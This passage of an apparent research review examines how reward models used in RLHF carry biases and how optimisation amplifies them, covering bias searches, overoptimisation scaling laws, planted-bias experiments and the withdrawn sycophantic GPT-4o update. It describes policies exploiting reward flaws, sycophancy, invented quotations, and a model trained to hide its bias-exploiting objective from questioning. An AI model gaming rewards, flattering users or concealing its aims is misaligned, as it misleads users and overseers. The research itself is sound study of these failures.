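The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two attributes, so a search that tested only the initial suggestions would have missed its bias toward triple spacing. The finding began with a typing error in one sampled answer. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 0.41-point lead means a predicted 60% chance that people will choose the triple-spaced version. The reward model also favored triple spacing on many other conversational topics, but not all.

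For questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favoured brief, unsourced quotations from named officials. One original answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor, "Jane Doe". Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem, so they tested an attribute they wrote themselves, the inclusion of specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a predicted 93% preference for the fabricated version. The judge preferred that version only 16% of the time.

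The reward model may have rewarded specific detail in general, without being able to detect that the detail was false. Adding equally specific true details to answers about real events would help show how much the falsehood affects the score.

Wang and colleagues saved money by comparing rewritten answers with the originals, whereas RATE rewrites twice. Using three rewriters reduces the risk from side effects but doesn't remove it, because all three may polish answers in similar ways. For triple spaces, a short program could make the change without altering any words.

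The researchers separately measured how often these attributes appeared in the original answers to prompts on the relevant topic, to check whether a policy would ever produce them.

| Attribute that passed the final test | Share of ordinary answers with it |
|---|---|
| Triple spaces | 0.0% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | 1.6% |
| Claim to learn continuously | 10.2% |
| Praise for a conspiracy believer's vigilance | 33.1% |

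A policy can learn to repeat a rewarded behaviour only after trying it. It would soon discover that praising vigilance is rewarded, but it might never type a triple space, and so never discover any reward for it.

### Testing the search with planted biases

To estimate what their search misses, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model, toward section headers, lists and openings such as "Sure". They raised the reward model's score for any answer with the planted attribute, lowered a simulated judge's score for the same answer, and added random noise to both scores. They then checked whether the language model in step 2 suggested that attribute.

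The search often succeeded even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect, but this may mean that the language model suggests familiar attributes regardless of the scores. All three planted biases were well known, so the test is weak evidence that the search could find something as odd as triple spaces. Success was most likely when an attribute appeared in some of the sampled answers but not nearly all of them. Each result comes from only ten trials, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

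### Explanations that must work both ways

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. An explanation might be that the higher-scoring answer restates the user's situation. To test this, another language model adds a restatement to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes the restatement from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The explainer learns to favour explanations that pass both tests.

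Testing in both directions guards against a rewriter that improves every text it edits, since the improvement would help an explanation pass the first test but make it more likely to fail the second. The table shows how many explanations passed both tests for three reward models, using 300 pairs the explainer had not seen in training.

| Reward model | Explanations from a fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
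|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass both tests. The trained explainer clearly beats that, but more than half of its explanations fail.

He and colleagues then used 50 pairs of answers to look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B. They kept explanations that passed the tests, and a language model filtered and grouped those that seemed unrelated to real quality. This left six suspected biases, including padding, polished wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The filtering did not use human preferences, so people may value some of the six. In one of the study's examples, an AI model has an expected accuracy of 70% with a variation of 2 percentage points. An answer that gave a range of 68% to 72% would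 quantify the uncertainty usefully. The rewritten answer also quantifies uncertainty, but it deserves a penalty because nothing in the prompt supports its confidence level of "80–90%".

Retraining reward models against the suspected biases raised average accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking, but extra training on ordinary preference data produced most of the same gain. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 76.2% with ordinary data, and to 78.7% with an equal amount of data targeting the biases.

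### Writing down what the score rewards

OpenAI researchers have tried to summarise a whole reward model as a written rubric. Their method, ARGO (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*), uses one language model to write candidate rubrics and a second to judge pairs of answers with each rubric. A rubric scores higher when the judge's preferences are closer to the reward model's predicted probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write better rubrics, and its next prompt includes notes on earlier attempts.

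ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first rewarded concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also rewarded accepting the user's premise and sounding confident. The second rubric put more weight on accuracy and following instructions, and penalised invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so their preferences may explain only part of the difference between the rubrics.

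ARGO has no reference standard of its own. The rubric describes what the reward model appears to reward, and people reading the rubric decide which items are distortions. ARGO uses complete answers to chat prompts, without artificial edits. This is an advantage, but it leaves the rubric open to the same confounding as other observational evidence.

Judges using the learned rubrics agreed with the ordinary users' reward model on about 76% of new pairs. This supports the rubric as a whole but not each line. Removing one line at a time and remeasuring agreement would show which lines matter. The other 24% of pairs may reflect preferences that the rubric doesn't describe. Describing a quirk that affects one pair in a thousand could raise agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training gives the rubric writer little reward for mentioning it.

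A rubric can also omit a strong preference of the reward model that the judge already shares. If the judge favours confident answers without being told to, it can match the reward model's choices using a rubric that doesn't mention confidence.

### When a search finds nothing

Skywork-V2-8B also appears in *One Bias After Another*, where it usually scored blunt answers above hedged ones and did worse when a correct solution was long. Neither pattern is among the ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed. They could hardly have found the effect of length, because they told the rewriters to keep answers about the same length.

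The search also misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because an attribute counts as a bias only if the judge prefers responses without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, and a judge with that tendency would not flag sycophancy in a reward model.

Some distortions appear only for certain prompts. Adding a list raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. The automated search found no candidates in 13 topics, but those topics might contain similar effects for narrower kinds of request.

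Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If one answer in 1,000 has some attribute, a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no examples. Noise can hide small effects. Suppose an attribute raises the score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. In a batch of 32 prompts, the size that Wang and colleagues used in most rounds, the average change would be negative about 13% of the time.

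Repeating a search gives a rough estimate of how much it misses. If one run finds ten distortions and an independent run finds eight, with four in common, the method ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the runs found 14, so about six remain. The method assumes that every distortion is equally easy to find. If the rewriters in both runs have to keep the length the same, neither run can find a length bias, and the estimate will leave it out.

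## Evidence from optimisation: what happens when the score is pursued

A reward model that scores answers higher for containing triple spaces does no harm if the policy never produces them. If training or selection ever encountered such answers, triple spaces could spread to everything the policy writes. Tests on a fixed set of answers show how the reward model scores that set, but the policy may later produce different answers.

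In this section, distortion means the quality lost by pursuing the score, a loss that researchers call regret. It is the gap, by some reference standard, between the best policy a developer could have had and the policy that the reward model's scores led to.

### From a rare error to the usual answer

The simplest way to pursue a score is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

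Suppose 98% of a policy's answers are ordinary, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks these perfectly. The other 2% contain an invented quotation that makes them worthless, but the reward model scores them above every ordinary answer. If the user is given the highest-scoring of n answers, the chance of getting a worthless one is 1 − 0.98^n. Otherwise the user gets the best of n ordinary answers, which has an average quality of n/(n + 1).

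| n | Selected answers with an invented quotation | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.13 |

Selection helps up to about n = 7, but by n = 100 users would be much better off with a random answer. A standard test would barely reveal this overoptimisation. Only 3.9% of random pairs from this policy contain exactly one bad answer, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is about 96%.

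If only one answer in 10,000 had the quotation, accuracy would be 99.98% and best-of-100 would select a bad answer 1% of the time. But a policy trained without limit could learn to give that answer to everyone. The harm a flaw does therefore depends on how often the starting policy produces answers that trigger it and how hard the developer optimises.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for what best-of-n does to any attribute g:

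(average g after selection) − (average g before) = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

Here U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one, and Cov is the covariance. When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero except for the very highest-scoring answers, so an attribute becomes more common if many of those answers have it.

An attribute's average effect on the score can therefore be misleading about whether optimisation will favour it. Suppose adding jargon lowers the score by 1 point in 90% of answers and raises it by 5 points in the rest. The average effect is −0.4 points and the skew is 10%, so an experiment with counterfactual pairs would show a penalty for jargon. Best-of-100 could still favour jargon, because the answers that gained 5 points are likely to be at the top.

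### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Some researchers have tried to bound regret without training a policy, by measuring the distance between two reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, much as you could subtract each prompt's average from a reward model's scores. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen mix of situations and converts it to √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the rewards then differ only in scale, and 1 if they are opposites.

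In the example with 2% bad answers, if the reward model scores ordinary answers at their true quality and bad ones at 1.1, the correlation is 0.86 and the distance is 0.26.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times K times this distance, where K measures how much more often an optimised policy reaches some situation than the chosen mix does. A policy that always gives the invented quotation does so 50 times as often as the starting policy, so K is at least 50 and the bound is too loose to be useful. A tighter guarantee would need a test set that resembles the optimised policy's answers, and developers don't have those answers before they optimise.

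Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, showed that EPIC doesn't bound worst-case regret as they define it. Their own family of distances bounds it from both sides, so a small distance is reassuring and a large one means that some optimisation could do real damage. But calculating these distances requires accounting for how the environment responds to the policy's actions, which for a chatbot in a long conversation includes what users write back.

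Both methods also need a reference reward that can score any answer, and nobody has such a function for human preference. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a model trained on a large human dataset as a stand-in, but this model too may share biases with the reward model being tested.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied the average error that developers normally measure. A low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model achieves that error and still leads to a policy with high regret. This is possible because an error on answers that the data rarely contain adds almost nothing to the average, as in the example with one bad answer in 10,000. They also found that similar problems remain when developers penalise drift from the starting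 policy.

More comparisons of the starting policy's answers may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, the version that best fits preferences between the starting policy's answers usually differs from the one that best fits preferences between a later policy's answers.

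Training a policy and examining its answers avoids these assumptions, but a good result can hide errors in the learned reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy chooses A, so the error shows only when A is unavailable and the policy chooses C over B.

### Overoptimisation with a model in place of people

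Observing overoptimisation directly takes many human judgements at many levels of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

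They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed these two curves:

- Best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first as optimisation increases, and β describes how strongly the gain then shrinks. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at about 150 answers per prompt. The gain would not disappear until about 24 million answers per prompt, so a developer using best-of-n might never see the decline.

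Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising drift had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

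Random error alone can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher proxy scores would bring smaller gains than expected but would never lower the gold score. The decline suggests that the errors get worse as answers become more extreme.

The study's main limitation is that no person judged the optimised answers. The gold model was a reward model trained on human preferences, and people might have stopped liking the answers well before the gold score peaked. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture and perhaps some biases. Later researchers have found the shape of the curves more useful than the 2022 numbers.

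Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M. The gain therefore grows roughly as

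√(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence).

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Under this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth. It also implies that the distance developers should let a policy drift grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The gold standard is again a model, so these results describe how well small reward models can imitate a large one.

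### Do tests on fixed answers predict the outcome?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one training set. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, with the others as proxies for it. For every pairing, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement that a policy gained by optimising the proxy.

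Reward model accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. In a further comparison of measures, accuracy had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67 with the two outcomes, compared with 0.17 and 0.06 for expected calibration error. Testing on more answers per prompt improved the predictions.

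Flipping labels at random mainly adds random error to a reward model. Real reward models also differ in their systematic biases, so accuracy may predict less well in practice than it did here.

Newer studies report both higher and lower correlations. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations and compares their benchmark scores with best-of-n results. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. It compares ordinary accuracy with a measure that also depends on whether the reasoning matches a reference.

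| Test on fixed answers | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ten models with flipped labels | Best-of-n, judged by a gold model | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, same ten models | PPO, judged by a gold model | 0.61 |
| Counselling benchmark | Best-of-n, similarity to counsellors' replies | 0.70 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n, similarity to counsellors' replies | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset | Average performance after RLHF | 0.37 |
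| Accuracy and reasoning on HelpSteer3 | Average performance after RLHF | 0.95 |

The last two figures are ordinary (Pearson) correlations and the others are rank correlations. None of the figures is precise. The p-values in *PRMB* imply a sample of about nine reward models, so a small change in the ranking could account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.63. The figure of 0.37 comes from models that all had accuracies between 73% and 76%. Models that close together are hard to rank by any measure, though a developer choosing among leading models faces the same difficulty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores are more closely linked to best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

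How well a reward model works in training also depends on the policy. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on its benchmark tracked best-of-n results well, but that a high-scoring reward model could still work badly in PPO if it came from a different family of language models than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on RewardBench didn't always lead to a better policy. When the reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

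Fixing a weakness in a reward model can also improve the policy trained with it. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) penalised extreme scores while training a reward model. Its accuracy on RM-Bench's complex tasks rose by more than 5%. A policy trained with it wrote 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

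A test aimed at one attribute can predict what will go wrong, which overall accuracy can't do. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the reward model's average scores for the two sets. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average.

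They then applied best-of-n selection to a different language model's answers. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. No one has tested the coverage-based index in reward-lens this way.

If a reward model penalises sycophancy on two thirds of questions, optimisation will still push the policy towards false agreement on the other third, even though the reward model looks safe overall. The test predicts only the direction of the change, and strong optimisation could reverse that direction if a few sycophantic answers have extremely high scores.

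In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to predict the trained policy itself. Their method needs several policies already trained from the same starting model on other rewards. It records how training changed each policy's log-probabilities for sample answers, then finds the weighted sum of these changes that best matches the new reward's scores. Adding that sum to the starting model's log-probabilities gives a preview of the new policy without further training.

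When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, the preview recovered most of the improvement that training would have produced. A "coverage score" (unrelated to the index in reward-lens) measures how well the weighted sum predicts the new reward on other answers, which helps users judge when to trust the preview. Most of the language experiments used a policy with only 0.6 billion parameters. A preview built from old policies is also unlikely to reveal a trick that none of them learned.

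### Useful and harmful differences in score

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still work poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can become extremely slow if the policy's answers all get nearly the same score. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores out may produce a better policy in the same training time. The spread depends on which answers the policy gives, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another.

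In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the source of the spread matters more than its size. They used reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A Skywork model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won no title there that year.

They call such a model oversensitive because it gives different scores to equally good answers. They measure this on a part of RewardBench 2 with several correct answers per prompt. Discriminative ability is the share of good–bad pairs in which the good answer clearly scores higher. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than 10% of the score spread for that prompt.

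| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

Oversensitivity matters in training because many algorithms use only an answer's score relative to others in the same batch, and some also rescale the differences. If two equally good answers score 0.51 and 0.49, rescaling can turn the scores into +1 and −1, and training will push the policy towards the first answer.

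To test how a policy responds to such differences, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions better. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words. The policy trained against this reward model got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it used more words such as "possibly". Its solution to a riddle began as "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub" and ended as a string of hedges.

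One remedy groups answers with similar scores and gives each group a single whole-number reward. In 10 of 24 comparisons using four public reward models, grouping improved the policy by more than one standard deviation. It did not make the policy significantly worse in any of the 24.

The second half of that result is weaker than it sounds, because each setting had only three training runs. With Skywork V2 and a strong limit on drift, average accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after grouping, but the drop wasn't significant because one failed run made the results so variable. Accuracy on the same test also fell after ordinary training on ArmoRM's raw scores, from 47.2% for the starting language model to an average of about 20%.

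### Policies that exploit a bias

In two experiments, researchers planted biases and then measured how far optimisation spread them. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee first trained a language model to link the quality of its answers with an irrelevant habit, mentioning "AI". When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't.

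The experiment then followed the normal steps of RLHF. GPT-4.1, standing in for people, ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.12%. A separate survey of people gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour "AI" as well as quality. Given pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had labelled the training pairs, preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of such comparisons, so the reward model's preference was a distortion by the labeller's standard.

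Answers that mentioned "AI" scored 0.61 points higher on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 65%. A report on fixed answers might have listed this as a moderate bias. Its effect depended on the optimisation method.

| Method | Answers mentioning "AI" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 selection | 20% | 60% |
| PPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| DPO, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model | 19.4% | 100% |

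Answer quality rose at the same time, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have seen steady progress. Selection also increased other planted biases, including promoting brands and claiming that one sex is superior.

The habit of mentioning "AI" spread under best-of-n selection even when the researchers used outside reward models that had no preference for the word. Those models chose the better answers, and the policy's better answers mentioned "AI" more often. No test of the reward model alone could have predicted this. When good and poor answers mentioned "AI" about equally often, the habit stopped spreading.

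The experiment shows that RLHF can amplify an irrelevant habit in this way, but not how often language models link bias and quality so tightly without someone training them to, or whether any would do so deliberately.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) first trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this second stage to test whether the model would exploit them anyway.

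DPO increased the policy's use of both the rewarded biases and the five that had never been rewarded. The documents had already introduced these behaviours, so the policy didn't have to discover them by chance. Further training taught the policy to conceal its objective, and its answers to automated questioning almost never revealed it.

In this experiment, a language model counted the biases that each answer used, and that count was the reward instead of a trained reward model's score. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can generalise from some described biases to others, but not how much real reward models encourage this.

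### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

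According to this account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

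In OpenAI's usual tests before release, the update scored well on fixed test sets, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The case shows that a leading developer's standard checks could miss a change in behaviour that users noticed within days. It only suggests that the thumbs-up signal caused the change, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish the weight it gave each reward or a comparison of versions trained with and without that signal. Shapira and colleagues' theory fits the company's explanation, since ratings that favour agreement should push a policy towards agreeing, but many other explanations could also fit a single incident.

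The thumbs-up ratings also recorded human preference. A reward model that predicted them perfectly would have had no distortion by that standard, and the trial with users seemed to confirm that people liked the result. The distortion appears only when the scores are compared with what users, or OpenAI, thought of the model's behaviour on reflection.

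## What one report leaves out

A developer choosing a reward model can't read thousands of scored answers, so someone has to condense the results into a table or a single number. Condensing them can hide a distortion or make one seem to exist when it doesn't. In this section, "distortion" has its general meaning, a systematic departure of scores from the reference standard a study uses.

### Effects that cancel out

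Suppose making an answer longer raises its score by 1 point on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other half. The average effect is 0, so length looks harmless in a report that gives only averages. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 73% preference for the longer version on half of the prompts and 27% on the rest. A policy trained on these scores would learn to pad some answers and cut others short. Reporting how much the effect varies between prompts (here, a standard deviation of 1 point) would reveal the problem.

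*One Bias After Another* tests whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. It measures how probable 4,800 answers were under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlates this with the reward. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlations ranged from −0.21 for Llama-2-7B to +0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ten correlations average 0.02, but the paper averages their absolute values, which gives 0.11.

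Pooling answers to different prompts can also make an effect disappear, as in this made-up example.

| Prompt | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 100 words | 5 |
| Rome | 200 words | 6 |
| Taxes | 300 words | 4.5 |
| Taxes | 400 words | 5.5 |

The correlation between length and score across the four answers is exactly 0, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores 1 point higher. Adding a constant to the scores of both tax answers would change this correlation without changing any predicted preference.

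*One Bias After Another* found this problem in an earlier correction for length bias, which adjusts scores using the overall relation between length and reward. On five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and in three models a positive correlation became negative. A report that gave only the pooled figure would have made the correction look successful, even though scores were still about as closely related to length as before among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-n selection compares.

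### Twenty chances of a false alarm

If researchers test 20 attributes at the 5% significance level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each attribute at the 0.25% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but misses more of the smaller real effects.

Picking out the largest result exaggerates its size. Suppose a reward model has no bias for or against any of 20 attributes, and researchers test each attribute on 100 counterfactual pairs. Every true skew is 50%, but each measured skew has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will average about 59%. A report headed "worst bias found" would present that number as a bias, though none exists. Testing the same attribute on new pairs would usually give a skew of around 50%.

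Readers can allow for this only if they know how many attributes the researchers tried, including any they left out of the report. The bias report in reward-lens gave eight finite results across two models. If there were no real effects, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of the eight would pass the 5% level.

### Where the categories are drawn

An overall score also depends on how someone divides quality into categories. Here are two imaginary reward models:

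| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90 | 70 |
| Safety | 60 | 78 |
| Average | 75 | 74 |
| Average after splitting safety into two categories with equal scores | 70 | 75.3 |

Model A leads when safety is a single category. Splitting safety into two categories, such as privacy and dangerous instructions, raises its weight from a half to two thirds and puts Model B ahead.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce MRMBench, a benchmark that gives reward models separate scores for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze a reward model and take h, the list of numbers it computes just before the final score. For each dimension, they train a small classifier to predict an answer's label from h, then test it on about 1,000 other answers.

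The labels come from two existing datasets that rate answers on four or five levels. Huo and colleagues merge these levels into two for the easy version of the benchmark and three for the hard version. This changes how some models compare.

| Reward model | Average, easy | Average, hard | Coherence, easy | Coherence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 76.2% | 50.2% | 72.6% | 21.4% |
| GRM-LLaMA-3-8B | 76.1% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 69.5% |

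The two models tie on the easy version and are 14 points apart on the hard one. More than half of that gap comes from coherence, where RM-Mistral-7B did worse than random guessing among three labels. The small classifier may have failed to learn the task, in which case the low score is weak evidence about the reward model.

Adding dimensions can also change how reward models rank. Huo and colleagues show how to extend the benchmark with fairness and ethics. On the original six easy dimensions, Eurus-RM-7B averages 78.4% and a reward model from AllenAI's Tulu 2.5 series averages 78.0%. With the two new dimensions included, the Tulu model leads, 77.4% to 77.0%.

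Huo and colleagues defend averaging the scores because each is a classification accuracy, but the same accuracy can mean different things on different dimensions. In the easy training data, 87% of answers are labeled as basic language, while only 53% are labeled as harmless. Eleven reward models get exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave nearly every answer the more common label. RM-Gemma-2B's results suggest the same on all six dimensions, and a reward model with a different base model gets almost identical figures.

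| Dimension, easy version | RM-Gemma-2B | Skywork v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 70.1% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| Average | 74.4% | 79.2% |

Skywork's lead of almost 5 points comes entirely from harmlessness. On the other five dimensions, it does no better than a model whose classifier was probably repeating the most common label.

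MRMBench also tests what information a reward model has, which may differ from what it rewards. FsfairX and ArmoRM get identical results on all six hard dimensions, although they turn h into a score in different ways. A developer also can't tell from Skywork's 81.9% accuracy on verbosity whether it gives verbose answers higher or lower scores.

The benchmark predicted training results well in one experiment. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with PPO. Average accuracy on the benchmark correlated with the policy's win rate at 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. The ten models differed only in their base model and in the amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data probably improved most qualities at once, so the experiment can't show that a low score on one dimension predicts a weakness in that dimension.

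### When the policy moves on

Training changes the policy's answers, so a report on a fixed set of answers can mislead a developer who has just corrected a bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, researchers trained a small Llama policy on a Skywork reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and held steady on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

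A simple calculation shows why a test on fixed answers could miss this. Suppose a score gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, the two attributes are equally easy to change, and a policy can move only one unit from its starting point. The policy gains the most reward by moving along each attribute in proportion to its weight, which means 0.89 units towards length and 0.45 towards confidence. If the developer removes the weight on length, the policy moves the full unit towards confidence, more than double its earlier shift. Reports from before and after the correction would still appear to show a clear improvement, because the weight on length would fall from 1 to 0 while the weight on confidence stayed at 0.5.

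*Reward Bias Substitution* proves the more general result that no score calculated on a fixed distribution of answers can distinguish between removing a bias, moving it to another attribute and overcorrecting it. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer. The paper reviews 30 published works on correcting biases and finds that none reports the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. It recommends optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then reporting any changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

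### Three studies of length and sycophancy

Three of the studies covered so far seem to disagree about whether reward models favour long or sycophantic answers.

| | Bharadwaj and colleagues | *One Bias After Another* | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Four, including Skywork v0.2 | Five, including Skywork-V2 | Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM |
| Length | Models favour longer answers more often than people do | Four models penalise verbose correct solutions, one rewards them | Skywork penalises length, ArmoRM is almost neutral |
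| Sycophancy | Models favour it slightly less often than people do | All five often favour a user's wrong answer | Both models penalise it |
| Size of sycophancy test | 85 pairs | Drawn from about 27,000 questions | 2 pairs |
| Reference standard | Majority of three people | Correct answer | No human judgements |

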